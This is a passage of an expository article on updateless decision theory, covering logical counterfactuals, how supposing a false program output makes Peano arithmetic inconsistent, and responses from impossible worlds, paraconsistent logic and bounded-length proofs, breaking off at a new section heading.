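# Logical counterfactuals and reasoning from inconsistent axioms in updateless decision theory

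## Updateless decision theory and the logic behind it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice which holds that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, the probabilities it assigns before updating on what it observes. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later work also appeared. UDT treats the agent as a computer program and compares its options by asking what would follow if the program gave one output rather than another. A deterministic program has only one output, so all but one of these questions assume something logically false. A claim about what would be true under such an assumption is called a logical counterfactual or, in philosophy, a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein knew of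 no formal method for evaluating these claims that was suitable for decision theory.

### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes a decision algorithm S that can read its own source code. S receives a string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai asked what the consequences are of S returning Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and one can trace how this changes the rest of the program's run. The choice also affects any program that calls a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S. Dai called this effect a logical consequence.

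This scheme treats the physical universe as another program that contains S. The agent has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output, the agent forms a probability distribution over those runs, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. The distribution comes from a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which Dai left unspecified because he regarded reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The post, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, did not yet use the name UDT.

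Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the same forum in March of that year. Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega's prediction is accurate, an agent whose policy is to pay ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends with $100 either way, so an agent using UDT pays.

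An agent that sees heads and updates on it compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses to pay. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents using either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, would refuse. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory rates it by how good a sign it is. Agents using either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

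After heads, a UDT agent hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing in return. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue for choosing by policy because such an agent can always adopt the policy of acting as if it had conditioned on its observations, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. This is correct when policies are evaluated from the prior, but someone who thinks an agent should do what is best in the situation it knows it is in will not accept that standard.

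An updateless agent still responds to observations, because it chooses a policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions. The best policy often gives the same action that ordinary updating would. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and the forecast is scored by a logarithmic rule. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also the probability that Bayesian updating gives.

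The 2009 scheme chose the best output for the input actually received. In 2010 Dai found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Without communicating, each copy picks option A or option B, and each gets $10 if the picks differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 has to work out what S(1) = A, its own choice of A, implies about S(2), the other copy's choice. If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both options appear to pay nothing. If it implies S(2) = B, both options appear to pay $10, so copy 1 may as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so neither gets anything.

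Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four in this case, and two of them give the copies different options. The algorithm picks one of those two by a fixed tie-break, and each copy then looks up the entry for its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

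The sum runs over the possible outcomes E. M(f, E) is the weight that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm implements the mapping f, and U(E) is the utility of E. Before it looks at any input, the algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and on input X it returns f*(X). Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, expresses the same idea with conditional probability. The agent picks the policy π that has the highest expected utility conditional on the statement that its algorithm always follows π. That statement is false for every policy except the one the algorithm follows.

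### The agent and the universe as programs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, simplified the setting to two deterministic programs. The agent program A() returns an action, and the universe program U() contains the agent and returns a utility. (Slepnev called them agent() and world().) There are no observations, so a policy is a single action. A() has access to the source code of both programs, so it is uncertain only about what it has not yet worked out. Slepnev's agent chooses by searching for proofs about the two programs, but the notation does not depend on that method.

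Neither program takes any input, so the code of U() alone determines the utility it returns. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asked in what sense A() could then control anything. Treating the place where U() calls A() as a variable that the agent sets fails if a programmer pastes the code of A() into that place, because no variable remains. It also fails if the universe contains a predictor that runs quite different code but always produces the same output as A(). Varying only the visible call would leave the prediction unchanged, and the agent would misjudge its situation. Nesov concluded that the agent has to infer from the two programs how the outcome depends on its action, and that the problem statement should not supply this dependence.

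### The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D) without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose both players run the same deterministic program and know that they do. U() then runs A() once for the agent and once for the opponent, and returns the agent's payoff.

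Causal decision theory evaluates an action by changing it while holding fixed everything that the action does not cause. The agent's action does not cause the opponent's, so the opponent's action counts as fixed, and the opponent cooperates with some probability p. If the agent cooperates, it expects 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p. If it defects, it expects 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is therefore better by 1 whatever p is. Both programs make this calculation and defect, so each gets 1.

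UDT instead considers what follows from each possible output of the algorithm that both players run. If A() returns C, both cooperate and the agent gets 2. If A() returns D, both defect and the agent gets 1. Since 2 is more than 1, A() returns C. The agent maximises only its own payoff.

Many decision theorists accept the causal verdict even against a perfect copy, because defecting does better whatever the opponent does. Those who reject it answer that this comparison uses the payoffs 3 and 0, which two identical programs cannot produce. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein agree with the causal side that if an outsider could rewrite one of the programs after the copying and before the game, the outsider should make it defect. The dispute is therefore about whether making a decision is like altering one copy or like settling what both copies do. The case for cooperating does not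 require a perfect copy. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90% of the time, whichever action the agent takes, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

UDT therefore varies the output of an algorithm, not the movement of one machine. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate the difference in *Functional Decision Theory* with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of what the other shows, although neither display affects the other. Like "6288 + 1048 = 7336", the statement "A() = C" is true as a matter of logic if it is true. Supposing a different sum means supposing that every working calculator shows it. It is much harder to say what else in arithmetic would have to change, and any exact answer needs some formal logic.

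### Arithmetic, proof and contradiction

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for 0, addition, multiplication, and the successor s(x), which is the next number after x. Its axioms include the rules that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and that x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), with similar rules for multiplication. PA also has an induction axiom for every property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

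A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. The last line is the theorem. In PA the number 1 is s(0) and the number 2 is s(s(0)), and a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, with the smallest logical steps left out, runs as follows:

1. x + s(y) = s(x + y) (axiom)
2. x + 0 = x (axiom)
3. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0) (from line 1)
4. s(0) + 0 = s(0) (from line 2)
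5. s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)) (from lines 3 and 4)

The length of a proof is the number of its lines or, by another convention, its symbols. This proof has five lines. The exact count depends on the proof system's rules, but under any reasonable convention some theorems have short proofs and others have only very long ones.

PA can also express facts about programs. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of logic course notes, states that every computable function has a formula that represents it in arithmetic. Therefore, if A() halts and returns C, PA proves A() = C, if necessary with a proof that records every step of the run.

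A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 to PA, for example, makes it inconsistent. The five lines above still prove 1 + 1 = 2, so 2 = 3. Different numbers have different successors, so 1 = 2, and by the same rule 0 = 1. But 1 is the successor of 0, and 0 is not the successor of any number, so the theory also proves that 0 = 1 is false.

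In classical logic the damage does not stay local. From any sentence P and its negation one can derive every other sentence Q:

1. P (given)
2. not P (given)
3. P or Q (from line 1, since P alone makes it true)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out P)

This is the principle of explosion. The derivation works for any sentence Q, such as "7 is even" or "U() = 3". An inconsistent classical theory therefore proves every sentence in its language, and a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

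### What arithmetic can prove about proof

Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is a mechanical task, so a formula of arithmetic can express that relation. From it logicians build the provability predicate. For a sentence φ, the formula □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ in PA. The sentence □(1 + 1 = 2), for instance, is true because the proof given above, written out in full, has such a number. The predicate meets three conditions, in which the arrow → is the classical "if … then", false only when the first part is true and the second false:

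- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a refutable sentence such as "0 is not equal to 0". Then ¬□⊥ means that PA does not prove ⊥, or equivalently, that PA is consistent. This sentence is usually called Con(PA).

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** Let T be a consistent theory with a decidable set of axioms, strong enough to represent the function that lets a sentence refer to its own code number, and let its provability predicate □ meet the three conditions. Then T does not prove ¬□⊥. In particular, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

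It follows that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the negation of Con(PA) is added as an axiom, even though that axiom is false, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of Con(PA) in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it.

**Löb's theorem.** Let T be a theory that meets the same requirements. For every sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

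By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, even though the formula just means that φ is true if PA proves it. When φ is ⊥, the formula is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a program A() searches through all the proofs of PA, one after another, for a proof of the sentence "A() = C", and returns C (cooperate) if it finds one. PA can prove from the program's code that if such a proof exists, the program will find it and return C. In symbols, PA proves □(A() = C) → A() = C. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves A() = C, so the search ends and the program cooperates. Benson-Tilsen applies the theorem to agents that search for proofs about the consequences of their own actions, where its consequences are less desirable.

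## Why supposing a false logical statement leads to an inconsistent theory

The most direct way to suppose a statement in a formal theory is to add it as an axiom and see what follows. An agent can evaluate cooperation by adding "A() = C" to Peano arithmetic, and defection by adding "A() = D". For a deterministic agent, all but one of these enlarged theories are inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves that an option has every utility at once.

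### The argument

Suppose that A() is a program that halts and that it chooses from a finite list of actions.

1. To evaluate an action a, the agent adds the sentence A() = a to PA and asks which utility U() then returns. It does this for every action on the list.
2. A deterministic program that halts has exactly one output, so A() = a is true for one action and false for all the others.
3. PA proves the output of every program that halts. If A() returns C, PA proves A() = C. It also proves that C and D are different, so it proves A() ≠ D.
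4. PA with the added axiom A() = D therefore proves both A() = D and A() ≠ D, and is inconsistent.
5. In classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. For every number u, then, PA with A() = D proves U() = u.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, an agent that returns C needs to derive that defecting would have given it 1. PA with A() = D does prove U() = 1 in the intended way, because both calls return D and the payoff for mutual defection is 1. But the theory also proves U() = 3, U() = 0 and U() = 1,000,000, and nothing in it identifies which value is right.

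The same thing happens if the agent adds no axiom and looks for conditionals instead. The classical "if … then" is true whenever its first part is false, so PA alone proves A() = D → U() = u for every u. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the actions High, Med and Low yield utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Their procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that PA proves sufficient for each. When they apply it to a program that always returns Low, PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore proves A() = Med → U() = 3. If the procedure examines Med before High, it stops there and names Med as the best action, although Med would give only 2.

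A similar problem arises with probabilities. An evidential agent rates an action by the utility it expects conditional on A() = a, and the probability of X given A() = a is P(X and A() = a) divided by P(A() = a). If the agent assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA, the divisor is zero for each action it will not take, and the ratio is undefined. Making the agent slightly random would give every action a positive probability, but the ratio could still mislead it, because it measures what would have made the agent act that way rather than what the action would achieve. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on the best action, the agent has suffered damage and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action may look worse than the poor one.

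### A digit of pi

The argument does not depend on agents or choices. It applies, for example, to the sentence "the billionth digit of pi is even". A program can compute the digit and halt, so PA proves which digit it is, and hence whether it is even or odd. If it is odd, PA with the added sentence proves that the digit is both even and not even, and so proves everything, including that U() returns any given utility. If it is even, adding the sentence that it is odd has the same effect. One of the two theories is therefore inconsistent, but someone who has not computed the digit cannot tell which.

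Nobody can compute the digits at much larger positions. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the digit in position 10^100 as its example and takes 0.5 as the intuitive probability that it is odd. PA also proves whether that digit is odd or even, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to write down.

### False sentences that arithmetic cannot refute

A false axiom makes a theory inconsistent only if the theory also proves the axiom's negation. Readers made this point in reply to an early version of *Paraconsistency and relevance* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2012). One of them said that a person can believe the moon is made of cheese without being able to derive every conclusion, as long as the person does not also believe it is made of something else. The argument above therefore requires PA to refute the unchosen actions, since their being false is not enough.

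Some false sentences can be added to PA as axioms without contradiction. If PA is consistent, the negation of Con(PA) is one of them. A consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. The models of PA with this false axiom contain the ordinary numbers and extra elements larger than all of them. One of these extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction in PA", which no ordinary number does.

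Supposing a false statement about a program's output can still give a consistent theory. For example, a program might search through the proofs of PA and return D if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, so "the program returns D" is false. But PA cannot refute that sentence, because refuting it would amount to proving Con(PA), which a consistent PA cannot do. Adding the sentence to PA therefore gives a consistent theory, which proves that PA is inconsistent but does not prove that 0 = 1.

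Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the same difference in terms of probability. A coherent assignment of probabilities, one that respects all logical relations, can leave the consistency of PA open. Someone who believes PA and later comes to believe Con(PA) can update by ruling out the models in which PA is inconsistent. But a coherent assignment cannot leave a digit of pi open, because the digit is the same in every model of PA. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a requirement for describing people's uncertainty about such digits.

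This exception does not cover an ordinary agent, because when a program halts and returns an action, PA proves that it returns that action. It can cover an agent that is not an ordinary program. The idealised agent that Soares and Fallenstein define consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The oracle lets the agent find out whether PA proves a given sentence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent goes through the outcomes in the order 3, 2, 1, 0 and returns the first action a it finds for which PA proves that A() = a implies the outcome.

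Suppose that PA refuted A() = D for this agent. PA would then prove A() = D → U() = 3, so the agent would find an action that provably yields 3 while checking outcome 3. Assuming that everything PA proves is true, U() would return 3, but two identical programs cannot produce that payoff. So PA does not refute A() = D. The agent moves on to outcome 2, finds a proof for cooperation and returns C. The sentence A() = D is false, yet PA with A() = D is consistent and proves U() = 1 and no other payoff.

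This success depends on PA being too weak to refute A() = D. The paragraph above is a proof that the agent returns C, and beyond PA it assumes only that what PA proves is true. A theory that includes this assumption as an axiom can therefore refute A() = D, and supposing defection in that theory leads to explosion again. To keep its suppositions consistent, the agent has to reason in a theory that cannot prove what it will choose. The chicken rule ensures this by telling an agent to take any action it can prove it will not take.

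### When the agent does not know its choice

An agent that is still deliberating does not know which of its suppositions are false. The LessWrong post *Uncertainty can Defuse Logical Explosions* argues that an agent uncertain of what it will do may notice no contradiction when it supposes either action. Likewise, mathematicians often derive consequences from both an unsettled conjecture and its negation. If their axioms decide the conjecture, one of these two lines of work takes place in an inconsistent theory.

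Suppose that A() runs for a trillion steps and then returns C. A proof that records the whole run has at least about a trillion lines. Long before completing such a proof, the agent can read the code of U() and derive U() = 1 from A() = D in a few lines, which is the answer it wants. But the theory became inconsistent as soon as the agent added A() = D as an axiom, because consistency depends on which proofs exist, not on which ones the agent has found. If the agent keeps reasoning, it eventually proves A() = C by recording the run, and it can then use the contradiction to prove any value of U(), so further reasoning makes its answers worse.

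The agent may also reach the contradiction well before its program finishes running, especially if its reasoning is easy to follow. If it can show from its own code that it always picks the action with the higher payoff, and can show that cooperation has the higher payoff, then it has a short proof that it does not defect, which contradicts the supposition that it does.

One can describe the ignorance with probabilities, but they must be imperfect. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, a post whose author does not accept the conclusion of the argument it sets out, points out that no computable probability distribution is coherent with respect to first-order logic, so a reasoner that a computer could run has to put some probability on inconsistent possibilities. An agent may then give A() = D a probability above zero and condition on it without dividing by zero. The result depends on how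 the agent has divided probability among inconsistent combinations such as "A() = D and U() = 1" and "A() = D and U() = 3", and its ignorance gives it no basis for favoring one over the other.

### Whether all counterpossibles are true

Philosophers of language met the same difficulty in ordinary English. On the standard analysis, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible worlds most like the actual one where P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there are no exceptions and the conditional is true whatever Q says. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* compares this to saying that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if the office has no zebras. Lewis described his reaction to an impossible supposition as a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

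Explosion has the same shape. An inconsistent theory has no models, so every sentence is true in all its models.

The standard example is about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds false, but the standard analysis makes both true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) calls those who accept this result vacuists and those who hold that some counterpossibles are false nonvacuists. Soares and Fallenstein use an example closer to computing, the widely disbelieved conjecture P = NP, which says that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. People can say how internet cryptography would fail if P = NP were true,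 and their reasoning would still seem sound after somebody proved the conjecture false.

Vacuists have to explain why some of these sentences sound false. Timothy Williamson says people use a rule of thumb. If Q and R contradict each other, people treat "if P were so, Q would be" and "if P were so, R would be" as contradicting each other too. This works when P is possible but fails when P is impossible, because both conditionals are then true. People accept that Hobbes would not have ended world hunger and wrongly conclude that the opposite conditional is false. Williamson compares this to "every golden mountain is a valley", which also sounds false but is true in classical logic because there are no golden mountains.

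Berto et al. try to rebut Williamson's arguments. According to Kocurek, one of their objections is that Williamson's rule of thumb implies that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" clashes with "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining", yet the two sound compatible. Williamson replies that people can override the rule when they see that it misleads. Kocurek observes that this makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample. He adds that many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false even when they know that the supposition is impossible and are not inclined to make the mistake about golden mountains.

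Nina Emery and Christopher Hill instead think that counterpossibles work like "if you lose, you lose", an empty truth that a speaker utters to convey something else, for instance that losing does not matter much. Kocurek objects that such implied meanings usually disappear under negation. "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, but a speaker can naturally deny that Hobbes would have ended world hunger by squaring the circle.

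How people use English sentences is evidence about what those sentences mean, but vacuism could be the right account of English without solving the agent's problem. If vacuism is true, "if A() returned D, U() would return 1" and "if A() returned D, U() would return 3" are both true, so an agent that ranks its options by true counterfactuals has no basis for choosing. It would need some other relation between actions and outcomes. Barbara Vetter's intermediate view offers one candidate. She holds that counterpossibles are trivial when they concern how things depend on one another, but not when they concern what follows from someone's evidence. For example, a detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith can say "if it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith", even if Smith turns out to have been abroad. On that reading, an agent could use its suppositions as long as its evidence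 left its choice open, which brings back the difficulty that the agent's ignorance of its choice may end too soon.

### Impossible worlds

Nonvacuists such as Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and Mark Jago usually keep the closest-worlds analysis but add impossible worlds, which one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes as ways things could not have been. Lewis rejected them because he thought other worlds are as real as this one. But most philosophers take worlds to be abstract objects, such as sets of sentences, and a set can contain "A() = D" and "U() = 1" without containing "U() = 3". A counterfactual is then true if its second part holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its first part holds.

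This allows a definite answer, but the answer depends entirely on which impossible worlds are closest. Suppose that A() returns C in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one impossible world, both calls to A() return D and U() returns 1. In another, the agent's call returns D, the opponent's call still returns C, and U() returns 3. The second world changes fewer particular facts, but the first keeps the rule that a program has only one output. UDT requires the first world to be closer, while the causal decision theorist's calculation corresponds to the second. Adding impossible worlds therefore does not settle the dispute between the two decision theories, which becomes a dispute about closeness.

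Kocurek reports that attempts to define similarity between impossible worlds have had varying success, and that Nolan and others appeal to context. That is a reasonable answer for speakers, who share purposes and can ask each other what they meant, but a decision procedure needs the similarity relation in advance. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it returned something other than its actual output, and how breaking them would affect other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful.

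Nonvacuists also disagree about whether any impossible world can be closer than a possible one. Nolan discusses a principle that rules this out, the Strangeness of Impossibility. David Vander Laan gives an example against it, in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional to evaluate is "if this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent". Even if PA is necessarily consistent, the program could print the word, because the computer could malfunction. Under the principle, the closest worlds where the word appears are then possible worlds where the machine is faulty and PA is consistent, so the conditional is true. Most people hear it as false. They keep the program working as written and let the arithmetic change, even though this takes them to an impossible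 world.

UDT likewise has the agent suppose that the algorithm itself gives a different output. If the agent instead supposed a fault in its own hardware, it would consider only possible worlds and learn nothing about its copy. The example supports UDT's reading of the supposition, but it does not show what else in arithmetic would change.

Some nonvacuists still count a counterfactual as trivially true if its supposition contradicts logic itself, as in "if it were both raining and not raining". Kocurek classifies "A() = D" as countermathematical because it contradicts arithmetic rather than the laws of logic, so an agent need not settle this dispute. Daniel Cohen and Nolan argue that if even contradictions of logic can be supposed nontrivially, a suitably chosen supposition can break nearly any general principle about counterfactuals. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak avoid this by reading such a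 supposition as a change in what its words mean, so that it expresses something possible. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would also be planets" may be imagining a different definition of "planet" and an unchanged solar system. Applied to an agent, "A() = D" would mean that the name A() stood for a different program that does return D. The agent would still have to know which program that was, and whether the opponent's code changed with it.

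### Paraconsistent logic

Another approach keeps the inconsistent theory and changes the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes someone who starts from inconsistent premises, such as a moral dilemma, and still reaches sensible conclusions. Stuart_Armstrong introduced these logics on LessWrong with UDT in mind. He hoped that relevance logics, which are paraconsistent logics that require a real connection between the two parts of a conditional, could express counterfactuals safely. Classical logic accepts "if Kennedy was shot in 1962, then Santa Claus is the Egyptian god of the dead" because the first part is false, since Kennedy was shot in 1963. People prefer "if Kennedy was shot in 1962, then Oswald was also shot in 1962", where the first part has some bearing on the second.

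To block explosion, a logic has to give up one of the rules in its proof. If the proof starts from the single sentence "P and not P", there are four candidates:

- From "P and Q", infer P. Armstrong considers this too basic to the meaning of "and" to give up.
- From P, infer "P or Q". Some paraconsistent logics reject this.
- From "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q. This is disjunctive syllogism, the rule that Armstrong chose to reject.
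- Use the conclusion of one proof as a premise in the next. Logicians almost never reject this, because they could no longer build on earlier results.

Disjunctive syllogism is invalid in the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox. In this logic a sentence can be true, false or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are all at least true to a conclusion that is only false. Suppose P is both true and false, and Q is only false. Then the premise "P or Q" is at least true because P is, and the premise "not P" is at least true because P is also false, but the conclusion Q is only false.

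An agent that gives up disjunctive syllogism can no longer infer Q from P and "if P then Q". In classical arithmetic "if P then Q" means "not P or Q", so this inference is disjunctive syllogism in another form, and it fails in the same case, where P is both true and false. When the agent supposes that it defects, "A() = D" is such a sentence, because the agent has assumed it and PA refutes it. The agent therefore cannot infer "U() = 1" from "A() = D" and "if A() = D then U() = 1". Relevance logics restore the step by adding a stronger conditional, but the agent has to prove that this conditional holds between its action and the outcome.

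In arithmetic, a contradiction can also make every equation between numbers provable without the principle of explosion. Let 0 stand for C and 1 for D. PA proves A() = 0, and the agent supposes A() = 1, so 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n. All numbers are then equal, and U() = u follows for every u from the rules for equality and multiplication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, paraconsistent logicians ask at minimum that a theory not contain every sentence. A theory could meet this standard and still prove every equation about U().

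To prevent the collapse, the logic would also have to weaken the rules for equality, or keep the computed fact A() = 0 separate from the supposed fact A() = 1. Separating them requires deciding which parts of arithmetic still hold under the supposition, which the logic was meant to determine for the agent. The commenter endoself made a related criticism of Armstrong's post, that nobody had explained why any particular paraconsistent logic was the right one for this problem. Armstrong replied that he was presenting these logics to see whether they were useful for UDT, not advocating them.

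### Limits on proof length

An agent could instead keep classical logic and stop before it reaches the contradiction. Several mathematicians unknowingly did something like this in the late nineteenth century, when they assumed that every property determines a set of all the things that have it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this principle by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. The principle had implied every sentence from the start, yet much of what people had proved with it survived in later theories with weaker axioms.

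The contradiction in naive set theory takes only a few lines to prove. Mathematicians avoided it because they rarely applied the comprehension principle to properties like Russell's, not because its proof was long. An agent that evaluates options mechanically cannot rely on this habit, and a simple search through all short proofs would find Russell's argument early.

Parikh built theories in which length does protect the reasoner. Parikh (1971), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, begins from the remark that repeated exponentiation leads in a few steps to numbers far larger than any that occur in experience. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes the construction. It starts from PA with symbols for functions such as exponentiation and adds a new predicate F(x), read as "x is a feasible number". Among the new axioms are these:

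- F(0)
- If F(x), then F(x + 1)
- Not F(θ), where θ is an expression for one particular, enormous number

The theory does not allow F in the induction axiom, because induction would immediately prove that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent. If θ were 3, one could derive F(1), F(2) and F(3) from F(0) in three steps, and F(3) would contradict the last axiom. The same derivation works for an enormous θ, but it takes θ steps.

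Shorter proofs of a contradiction exist, but Parikh showed that they cannot be too short relative to θ. If the theory has a short enough proof, relative to θ, of a sentence B that does not mention F, then PA already proves B without the new axioms. Carbone (1999) writes in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* that short enough proofs in this theory "can only prove true statements of arithmetic". Buss calls such theories almost consistent. They are locally consistent theories, which have no short proof of a contradiction but may have a long one.

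The number θ must be far larger than the proofs one wants to allow. Sazonov (1995), in *On Feasible Numbers*, takes θ from the sequence that starts at 1 and raises 2 to the previous term at each step: 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. An axiom that 2^1000 is not feasible would be too weak. No one could count up to 2^1000, but a proof of manageable length can use intermediate lemmas to show that 2^1000 is feasible, which contradicts the axiom. To prevent this, Sazonov forbids lemmas in general form, which is close to the option that Armstrong thought logicians almost never take. Silver (1998), in *unsurveyability*, quotes a message from Sazonov saying that with Parikh's much larger θ, the shortest contradiction has more than about 2^1000 symbols. Silver asked whether any of these systems were natural rather than made up for the purpose.

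An agent's suppositions lack the two features that make Parikh's theory safe. Parikh's false assumption concerns a new predicate, and short proofs from it don't establish any false statements of ordinary arithmetic. The agent's assumption, A() = D, is itself a statement of ordinary arithmetic, and the agent adds it to derive other false statements, such as U() = 1. Parikh could also make the shortest proof of a contradiction as long as he liked by choosing a large enough θ. In PA with A() = D, the length of that proof depends on the agent's code, and it may be very short if the agent is fast or transparent. Even if the proof is long, the agent needs a reason to regard the early theorems as the right ones. Shipman (2019), in *Examples of paraconsistent systems*, asked for an inconsistent system in which a contradiction takes too long to derive and the sentences have a meaning that makes the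 easily proved ones true. For a theory that supposes a false output, such a meaning would amount to an account of logical counterfactuals.

The agent might at least want a guarantee that no contradiction has a proof short enough for it to find. For a theory T and a number n, the bounded consistency statement Con_T(n) says that T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. If Con_T(n) is true, a theory like PA can prove it by checking the finitely many proofs of that length, but their number grows exponentially with n. Pudlák (1986), in *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements*, asked whether a theory can prove its own bounded consistency with a feasible proof, which Gödel's theorem leaves open. A large class of theories with finitely many axioms can do so, with proofs whose length grows only polynomially in n.

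*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) considers adding a new axiom φ to T. For the same class of theories, it shows that T has proofs of this moderate length for the bounded consistency of T with φ whenever Elementary Arithmetic, a weak theory, proves that adding φ preserves consistency. Pudlák conjectured that no such proofs exist when φ is the statement that T is consistent. Nobody has proved any case of this conjecture, and a proof would also settle a major open problem about the limits of efficient computation.

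These results concern true axioms φ, and Monroe leaves out false ones. If the shortest contradiction in PA with A() = D has L symbols, its bounded consistency statement is false for every n ≥ L, so no sound theory proves it. For smaller n the statement is true, but the results don't guarantee a proof shorter than the exhaustive check, and an agent that doesn't know L can't tell in advance whether the check will succeed. Proposals that score a sentence by comparing the lengths of the shortest proofs for and against it use no fixed limit on proof length. Other decision procedures don't require the agent to add A() = a to its axioms.

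## False conditionals that a proof-searching agent can prove about itself

Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of UDT uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) unchanged. For each action a, the agent looks for a number u such that PA proves the conditional A() = a → U() = u. It then takes the action with the highest u. This variant, also called *ambient decision theory*, uses formal proofs in place of Wei Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition".

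The agent never assumes A() = a, so it never reasons in an inconsistent theory. But the principle of explosion still causes a problem, because if PA proves that the agent does not take a, it also proves A() = a → U() = u for every u. A conditional that is provable only for this reason is a spurious counterfactual. It is true as a statement of arithmetic, but it is usually wrong about what taking a would achieve.

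### Evaluating another program and evaluating oneself

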